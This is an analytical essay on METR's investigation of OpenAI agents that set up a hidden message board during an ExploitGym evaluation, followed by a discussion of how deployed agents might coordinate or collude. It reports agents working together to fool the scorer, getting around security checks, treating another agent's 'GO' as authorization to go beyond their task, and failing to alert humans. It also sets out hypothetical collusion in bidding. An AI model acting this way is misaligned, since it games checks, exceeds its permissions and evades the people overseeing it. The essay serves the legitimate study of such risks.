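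The evidence on who wrote the messages is strong. METR traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that posted them, and another six to a likely author. It had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and estimates that these cover a bit over 90% of activity on the board. Agents had altered small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts, but the only alterations METR found were obvious tests.

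METR's account of the agents' goals and how well they worked together is less certain. Most transcripts were too long for people to read, so METR used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis, and agents running that model had taken part in the incident. The model made mistakes that METR did not notice for some time, such as omitting a large amount of data from a draft chart. METR warns that the model may also have made the agents look more coordinated and impressive than they were, and cannot rule out that the model lied.

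OpenAI also limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts date from July 7 or later, so METR did not study how the first board began in May. OpenAI could remove non-public information and allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased the rest. According to METR, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the report notes it. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It says it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some decisions about wording and redactions, but it stands by its conclusions.

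### Names, mailboxes and orders

The agents needed others to see their messages among millions of entries. The tool they used to list the store's contents sorted names in reverse alphabetical order, so they began each message with "zz" to put it at the top. METR thinks the founder may have taken the idea from an existing entry called "zzhacked".

Agents also named themselves, often after their task number or the program they had to attack. These names let them address each other and keep up longer exchanges. METR found that a name usually belonged to one agent throughout, with some mix-ups.

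Personal mailboxes were slower to catch on. On the evening of July 9, an agent created a folder for messages to itself and announced it on the board, but nobody ever used it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, because the main list had become too long. A few minutes later, it tried to write to a colleague's mailbox, but the colleague had none. By July 11, its own mailbox held 12 messages. Another agent then looked into a newly created mailbox and set up its own, which went on to collect 124 entries.

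The first mailbox failed because a mailbox is useless until others write to it, just as one player gains nothing by being the only one to stop babbling. But the agents could explain the practice in English, so it spread within two days. They also had a reason to adopt it, because listing the whole board meant reading a huge number of entries.

Some agents began to manage others. About ten hours after the main board started, a new agent with the same task as the founder joined and said it had a much larger budget for the task. The founder sent it a file of notes and let it take over. The successor then gave out hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board during its active periods. Agents that received them often passed parts of the work to other agents. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with the successor.

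The rules for avoiding conflicts worked unevenly. In one case, a team had agreed that only one agent, the owner, could change a shared file, but the file disappeared and the owner did not respond. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to break the rule. It looked at how long an agent had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked it.

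In another case, an agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it. Nobody answered in time, and it went ahead. Agents also overwrote each other's work or ignored requests from other agents to pause, and some complained about this on the board.

One agent's message could change what another did, for better or worse. One agent had stopped because it recognized that its next step was outside its task. Another posted GO with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorization and continued. On another occasion, an agent asked whether to email a dataset's owner to request access. A second agent vetoed the idea as manipulation of an outsider, and the first dropped it.

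These cases show positive listening more directly than message counts do, because the agents mention in their reasoning the message that changed their plans. METR could not rerun the research model with a message removed, because OpenAI had locked it away after the incident.

Because a word like GO could set off a step, it was important to know who had posted it. On July 13, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an unintended step. Agents then started signing messages cryptographically. An agent would publish a key that the others could use to check that later messages came from the same source. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published keys and posted 429 signed messages.

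A signature of this kind takes the real author almost no effort to produce and is practically impossible for an impostor to forge. It therefore meets the requirement that a reliable signal be harder for liars to send, without the waste of an expensive degree. But it proves only who wrote a message, not that the message is true or that its author has any right to give orders. At least one agent also seems to have acted on a signature without checking it.

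Some agents read the board and refused to take part. OpenAI quotes one that called the activity "clearly unethical". But METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did. One agent that discovered a private key in its logs posted a call for urgent action on the message board instead of alerting a human.

One newcomer called the board a "covert mailbox", but METR found that the agents rarely reasoned about hiding from people. When they did reason about concealment, it was mostly about fooling the automated scorer or getting around automated security checks.

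### What drove agents to the board

Agents mostly discussed tasks that they could not solve. None of OpenAI's models had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%. Yet these made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about

(0.93/198) ÷ (0.07/700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved.

Part of this difference may be because an agent that is stuck keeps looking around, so it has longer to find the board than one that solves its task and can stop. OpenAI also does not know exactly how many tasks were impossible. According to METR, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be exploited through the intended weakness. That is more than the 22% that OpenAI's models never solved, perhaps because OpenAI's version of the test did not check which weakness an agent had used.

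Participation also rose with reasoning effort, meaning how much a model can write while working out what to do. OpenAI gave some agents far more than its products allow. These agents may have had more time to find the board rather than a greater inclination to communicate. If an agent has a 1% chance of finding the board in each hour of work, it has about a 10% chance of finding it within ten hours and a 52% chance within 72 hours. But OpenAI also reports that some agents turned to riskier methods as they used more effort, so both their opportunities and their behavior may have changed.

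Stored messages made it much easier for agents to find an audience. Agents that OpenAI launched later could still read a message left in a folder name, whereas a call in the grid world of Reggia and colleagues reached only agents that were nearby at that moment. When OpenAI started more agents on July 10 and 11, many of them found a working board with instructions, shared tools and tasks to take on.

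The agents' interests also largely aligned. One agent's success did not lower another's score, many had the same problem, and some had exactly the same task. METR did not notice agents trying to benefit from others' work while withholding their own. A few made explicit trades, such as watching over each other's files, but most shared what they found without asking for anything in return.

The May agents were working on a spreadsheet and a protein file, so the behavior does not depend on cybersecurity tasks. In both May and July, agents faced tasks they could not complete and could reach a store that other agents also used. But OpenAI did not vary these conditions separately, and METR's transcripts come almost entirely from agents that had contact with a board. To find out which conditions were necessary, researchers would need to compare these agents with similar ones that never looked for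 others, or that looked and found nobody.

The July agents also ran without many of the safeguards in OpenAI's products, because the company wanted to measure their full abilities. In a later test, adding ChatGPT's instructions and software reduced agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. This suggests the attack is a poor guide to how often customers' agents would do something similar. The test is much weaker evidence about message boards, because an agent can leave a note in a shared store without compromising anything.

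### Did anyone train them for it?

OpenAI trains its most advanced models to use a collaboration tool that lets an agent start helpers, give each a part of its task, and exchange information with them. The company trained the research model behind most of the July activity to collaborate with other agents and to be persistent.

OpenAI believes agents generalized from this tool to improvised channels, which would explain some of what METR saw. Agents on the board had separate tasks, but they divided up work, accepted assignments and reported results as though they shared one. A researcher METR spoke to said that training agents to collaborate could also explain why they treated messages on the board as instructions.

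Training may also have had a more direct effect. According to OpenAI, the research model was in training while agents were using the earlier message board. The company deleted the messages when it rebuilt the store in July, but the model would have kept anything it had already learned from using them.

OpenAI gives a made-up example of how training can reinforce such contact. An agent puts its answer to question 12 into a web address that other agents can see, and asks for the answer to question 19. If another agent replies and both score higher, training strengthens the behavior that led to the exchange, even though training rewards only correct answers.

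OpenAI says that the reinforced behavior probably made the idea of a message board more obvious. It does not claim that training made the idea automatic, and the founder of the July board did not act as if it were. The founder spent seven hours on other ideas and thought of writing to other agents only after it had seen traces of them and given up on its task.

The explanation that nobody trained the agents for it fits the mailboxes and signatures best. The agents developed these within days during an evaluation, when the model's parameters were fixed, although the model had learned about both from human text. The explanation fits the July board less well, because improvised contact had already occurred during training. The May 12 note is harder to judge. The agent that wrote it worked out the idea step by step, but OpenAI's account implies that practice with the collaboration tool had prepared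 models to see other agents as potential partners.

A controlled comparison could settle much of this. OpenAI could train two copies of a model, one with the collaboration tool and one without, and give both the same impossible tasks and the same shared store. A second pair of copies could differ in whether agents were able to reach each other during training.

The behavior was not limited to one model. Of METR's 1,196 ExploitGym transcripts that mentioned the main board, 122 came from GPT-5.6 Sol. But neither report gives the number of agents running on each model, so we can't tell which model's agents were more likely to join.

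### Whether the board helped the agents

The agents' main goal was to find a general way to make the scorer accept answers to impossible tasks. METR found no sign that they had succeeded by July 13. Early on July 12, many runs ended suddenly, including those of the most important coordinators, so we don't know what the agents would have achieved with more time.

A single agent could not have done some of their experiments. An agent's run ends when it submits an answer, so it cannot watch the scorer and try again. With a message board, one agent could submit while the others learned from what happened. On July 11, one such attempt gave the remaining agents a small piece of information about how scoring began.

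METR believes the agents reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. It also admits it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. Nobody has compared the agents on the board with an equal number working separately, so the milestones could partly reflect the enormous amount of work done rather than the coordination.

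The experiments could be risky for the agents that carried them out. One agent volunteered for a test that might end its run, announced it on the board, and never posted again. Over the next ten minutes, the others expressed worry and finally warned everyone not to repeat the test, which had apparently kept the volunteer from finishing.

Many volunteers thought they had little to lose. Within hours of the first message, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags. But they had read in ExploitGym's paper that the scorer would also check how an agent had found its flag, and they assumed it would reject theirs. OpenAI's version did not check this. According to METR, the agents could have received a perfect score by submitting the flags they already had.

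The agents therefore sacrificed more than they believed. The board also helped spread the mistake, because experienced agents explained the supposed rule to newcomers. An agent working alone could have made the same error after reading the paper, but once hundreds of agents were planning around the rule, each newcomer found many others who already assumed it was true. OpenAI concludes that the agents did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score".

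Other wrong ideas also spread. When some agents' sandboxes unexpectedly restarted, others announced patterns in the timing based on very little data. One persuaded other agents to speed up their plans before a predicted wave of restarts, which did not come when it had said it would.

These agents did not see their scores while they worked, and their parameters did not change, so unlike the learners in signaling games, they could not learn to stop sending messages that did not help. They kept communicating because they expected it to help. Heavy use of a channel is therefore evidence that agents think it is useful, but it doesn't show that they are right.

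It is unclear why some agents gave up their own chances for the group. A reader commenting on *reward sacrifice in the hugging face incident may generalize* suggests that no one had to train them to value a group's reward. Training may teach agents to follow instructions they find in their environment because this usually leads to reward, and they may then keep following them even when that means giving up their own score. The reader acknowledges that this explanation assumes OpenAI rewards helper agents in some of its training.

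The agents' reasoning gives some support to this idea. One reluctant volunteer told itself to "obey collective". But it also reasoned that its chances were poor, so having little to lose may have mattered as much as the instruction. Agents that expect to succeed could help distinguish these explanations, because they should still volunteer if they simply follow instructions but refuse if they weigh their own chances.

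METR describes one agent in that position, which had proposed the experiments on the scorer and prepared one of its own. Shortly before submitting, it estimated that its answer had a better than 90% chance of being right, so it decided the experiment was not worth the risk and deleted it.

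## Which of the conditions deployed agents meet

Customers' agents have tighter limits than OpenAI's July agents had, but many of them have permission to communicate, which the July agents lacked.

### How companies deploy agents in late 2026

Some agents work as a team on one person's request, as in OpenAI's collaboration tool and xAI's model Grok 4.2. According to Forlini, Grok 4.2 has four named agents, and one user describes them as debating internally and checking each other's facts.

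Other agents belong to a workplace. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* describes agents that run on Codex, the company's coding agent, and have a cloud workspace for files, code, tools and memory. Reynar (2026), in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, describes one that watches public forums and Slack for comments on a product and turns them into tickets for the team. According to product notes from OpenAI (2026), developers who build their own agents can use durable sessions, in which an agent continues its work from one turn to the next. They can run the agents in sandboxes that OpenAI hosts or on their own infrastructure. Agents on the same software project may never address each other, but they read and edit the same code, tickets and notes.

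Each personal agent acts for one person. OpenAI launched its Dots in September 2026. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on December 2 the company opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things through the accounts their owner connects. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* calls them an extension of their owner. Meta's Muse does similar work and, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), can also negotiate.

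Some websites bring different people's agents together on purpose. Hugging Face hosts spaces where anyone can add an agent, and the agents coordinate through a shared message board. The board is much like what OpenAI's agents built, except that the owners of the agents on Hugging Face know about it.

### Where each condition holds

The table compares the three kinds of deployment. The entries follow from how the products work, not from counts of what agents have written to each other.

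| Condition | Team on one request | Agents in one workplace | Different people's agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private information worth sharing | Yes, if they split the work | Yes | Yes, but owners may want it kept private |
| Common interest | High | High within a project | Anything from shared plans to rivalry |
| Lasting shared medium | Supplied | Code, tickets, chat | Only through connected apps and websites |
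| Repeated contact with memory | During the task | Yes, if files or memory last | Common among colleagues, rare among strangers |
| Feedback on success | Usually quick | Quick for code, slower otherwise | Clear for purchases |
| Low cost of signaling | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the owner must approve |

Keeping agents apart can make their private information more useful to share. Reynar imagines a software vendor emailing an agency's office manager that a yearly plan will renew on November 1 instead of December 1. The operations lead had planned to cut paid seats before December 1. The office manager's dot may notice the email, but the operations lead's dot never sees it. Reynar's company sells a product that passes on such news, so he has a reason to stress the problem. But the gap follows directly from giving each agent access only to its owner's accounts.

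Agents on separate computers can also share a medium. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that each dot has its own computer and works across the apps its owner connects. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) puts the number of available apps at more than 4,000. Two colleagues' dots can therefore have separate disks and still read the same Slack channel.

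At OpenAI, agents already ask their users' coworkers for help. Willison (2026) quotes the company's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that many staff connect ChatGPT to Slack, and that people dislike getting these requests from a coworker's ChatGPT. A company could respond by having agents ask other agents instead. That would spare people the interruptions but produce a growing body of messages that few people have a reason to read.

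Memory lets an agent build on earlier contact only if it meets the same partner again. A dot keeps its context as its owner moves between ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Teams, and Muse remembers details its owner mentioned once, but those memories are mainly about the owner. Two colleagues' agents that schedule meetings with each other every week could still develop shared habits, while an agent that buys a used bicycle from a stranger probably won't deal with the seller's agent again.

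Because the agents share English, they need feedback less to start communicating than the agents in the urn models did, but feedback matters more for codes. A coding agent finds out within minutes whether a colleague's abbreviation led it to edit the wrong file, but a personal agent that misreads a hint about someone's budget may never learn of the mistake.

Lack of capability now rules out few deployed agents. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* quotes OpenAI as calling its models "powerful, persistent, and collaborative". GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the July activity. Dots now run on newer models, and OpenAI saves computing power by sending some tasks to those that use less of it. These models might be less likely to invent a code, but in Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' experiments, weaker models could learn codes that stronger ones had made.

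How much work it takes to send a signal depends on the channel. A comment in a shared document takes one short step, but Muse checks with its owner before it sends an email. Needing approval makes email a poor way for agents to chat, but it also means the owner has to review every useful message.

### Are copies of a model like kin?

The robots that shared food most reliably were genetically identical, and deployed agents are often copies of one model. It is tempting to conclude that they will help each other for the same reason. In Hamilton's rule, relatedness is the weight on the benefit to others. The corresponding weight for an AI agent, *w*, is how much its goals count another agent's success. It has a reason to help when

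*wb* > *c*,

where *b* is the benefit to the other agent and *c* is the cost to itself. Helpers on one request have a *w* close to 1, because any of them can contribute to the same result. Having the same parameters does not by itself give agents this weight.

Meta says that Muse can get its owner more for a car. Suppose the buyer uses Muse too. The seller would accept $9,000 and the buyer would pay up to $11,000. Both owners want a sale, but each extra dollar on the price helps the seller and hurts the buyer. If each agent works faithfully for its owner, the buyer's agent should not reveal the $11,000 limit, even though the seller's agent runs the same model.

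Reinforcement learning, at least in its simplest form, does not reproduce kin selection either. In that form, the reward for a run changes only the probability of the actions in that run. When a robot leads its identical twin to food, the twin's success passes on the genes for leading others to food. But when agent A gives agent B an answer, B's higher score reinforces only what B did, such as asking for help and using the reply. A's decision to answer isn't reinforced unless A's own score also rises.

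A shared team reward or a trade provides that link. In OpenAI's made-up example of two agents that swap answers, each gives and receives in the same run, so training can reinforce both. Copies that train on separate rewards should therefore learn to ask and to trade more easily than to give without getting anything back. Yet most agents on the July board gave without asking for anything in return. OpenAI's explanation, that they generalized from permitted teamwork, accounts for this better than kinship does.

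The July agents also seem to have considered tasks when choosing partners. METR describes "exact task teams", in which agents joined others with the same task, which they called their exact duplicates. This fits the idea that *w* comes from what agents are trying to do, but it is weak evidence against kinship because most of the agents that could have joined were copies of one model.

Copies of a model reliably share expectations, which makes them easier for each other to interpret. If a model habitually opens a negotiation at 90% of the most it would pay, a seller's agent running the same model can infer from an offer of $9,900 that the buyer's limit is $11,000. The offer is a cue that the seller's agent can use against the buyer. Similarity can therefore help agents coordinate when their owners' interests agree and exploit each other when they don't.

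### What each risk requires

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report by Hammond, Chan and colleagues, sorts failures by the agents' incentives. Agents with the same goal can fail to coordinate, agents with different goals can end up in conflict, and agents can collude by cooperating where people don't want them to. Collusion in this sense would include the OpenAI message board even if no outsider had lost anything by it. Splitting collusion into the three risks used here matters because each requires different conditions.

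Unsanctioned coordination requires some common interest and a medium. Workplace agents have both, especially coding agents on the same project. They also have a permitted way to share most of what they know, so they have less need to improvise one. They are more likely to agree on something unsanctioned than to communicate in an unsanctioned way. For example, two coding agents could openly discuss a failing test in a ticket and decide to delete it.

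Personal agents that belong to strangers have less reason to cooperate, but a shared obstacle can give them one. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that services are preparing for large numbers of agents that keep trying to get tickets, goods or services for their users. Two agents trying to book the last table at a restaurant are rivals, but if a faulty booking page blocks both, each would benefit from learning any workaround the other finds.

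The agents can meet somewhere that neither developer owns. In September 2026, Willison highlighted the discovery that OpenAI agents had also used public wikis.

A deliberate covert channel also requires a reason not to write openly. Disguising a message takes effort and makes misreading more likely, so agents gain nothing from it if an open message would do. The July agents mostly wrote plain English. Dineen and colleagues, by contrast, told their agents to withhold a fact, so any message that conveyed it was forbidden. Deployed agents are in a similar position when their task rewards sharing information that their instructions tell them to withhold. For instance, a company might tell two sales agents to win a joint contract but not to discuss each other's clients.

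Even when agents have no reason to hide anything, their messages can become hard to read if shorter ones save time or money. Personal agents face some pressure of this kind. OpenAI's staff describe Dots as "compute-heavy", and the company says its latest models do better on demanding tasks while using fewer output tokens, the pieces of text a model writes. That reduction covers all of a model's output, so it does not show that agents have started to abbreviate their messages to each other.

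Collusion requires a gain at someone else's expense, which is possible even when the agents' owners are rivals. For example, two people's agents might bid against each other every week for an item that each owner values at $100 and the seller would sell for $50. If the agents compete, the price rises to about $100 and neither owner gains anything. If they take turns, one owner gains $50 each week, an average of $25 per owner, and the seller gets $50 a week less.

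The agents can do this without messages if they can see who won before. They do need to meet repeatedly and have some way to settle who stays out first. Copies of one model have an advantage here because both may expect it to be the same agent, perhaps the one whose owner's name comes later in the alphabet. So personal agents may have the best opportunities to collude of the three kinds of deployment, even though their shared medium is the weakest, as long as they keep meeting in the same market.

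### Removing a condition and what it costs

Separate storage limits how many agents can find a note. Suppose each stuck agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaving one. Among 20,000 stuck agents, the chance that at least one does so is about 86%. If they all share a single store, the other 19,999 can find the note. If each of them has a 0.1% chance of reading it and helping, the note is almost certain to get a reply. If the developer divides the agents evenly among 1,000 stores, an agent is still likely to leave a note, but only 19 others can find it, and the chance of a reply falls below 2%. An agent that understood this would also have less reason to leave a note.

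The same division stops useful discoveries from spreading. If one agent in a software project finds that a package is broken, agents in the other 999 stores have to find out for themselves. The division may not be possible when agents share code, because they need to see each other's changes.

In its pilots of specialist dots, which handle a defined job such as procurement, OpenAI gives each agent its own identity and credentials, according to Reynar. Many July agents instead shared one login. Separate credentials let a company decide which store each agent can use, so it can keep the procurement agent out of the customer support files. Two agents would still share any place that both need for their work.

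A developer can also let agents read a medium without writing to it. Dots use read-only tools when they look for ways to help in the background. An agent limited to such tools could notice that its owner had forgotten to send an invoice, as one early tester's dot did, but could not send it. The read-only limit has to cover side effects too, because a permission that seems only to fetch things may also allow writing. According to METR, agents could create the folders that served as messages with only the minimal permissions needed to install packages.

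Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) describes the general trade-off. By May 2026, the company routinely gave Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. Anthropic says this access has made its developers more productive. The damage an agent could do grows with its access, but reducing that access would mean losing some of the work it was granted for.

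Another option is to remove the private information. If the operations lead's dot could read the vendor's email, the office manager's dot would have nothing to tell it. But removing all private information would sacrifice privacy, since a company would have to let every agent read everyone's mail. This could hardly work for personal agents, because an agent that negotiates for its owner has to keep the owner's limit secret.

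Erasing an agent's memory after each task makes it harder for the agent to develop habits with a partner, but the agent then has to relearn its owner's preferences. Erasing only what it remembers about other agents would let it keep those preferences. That would not help prevent the habits if the agents can look up the same history in a shared file or a public list of past sales.

Agents with separate rewards can still have interests in common. OpenAI's agents had separate scores, but a general way to fool the scorer would still have helped all those with impossible tasks. To make them rivals, a developer would have to let one agent's success lower another's score, for example by rewarding only the best tenth. Agents would then lose by giving away answers or warning each other about a broken tool, and could gain by sabotaging each other's work. Yet Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs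 learned to keep prices high even though they were rivals in a market.

Giving agents solvable tasks removes much of their motive to look for help in forbidden places without limiting permitted teamwork. But developers often can't tell in advance which tasks are impossible. ExploitGym's impossible tasks, for example, were unintentional. A developer can instead give an agent partial credit for reporting that a task seems impossible. However, if the credit is 0.3 and solving the task earns 1, an agent does better to give up at once whenever its chance of success is below 30%. The developer can reduce this early quitting by checking some reports and giving credit only for correct ones.

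Such a report is a signal to a person who wants to receive it. Agents would have to learn to send these reports, since almost none on the July board considered alerting a human.
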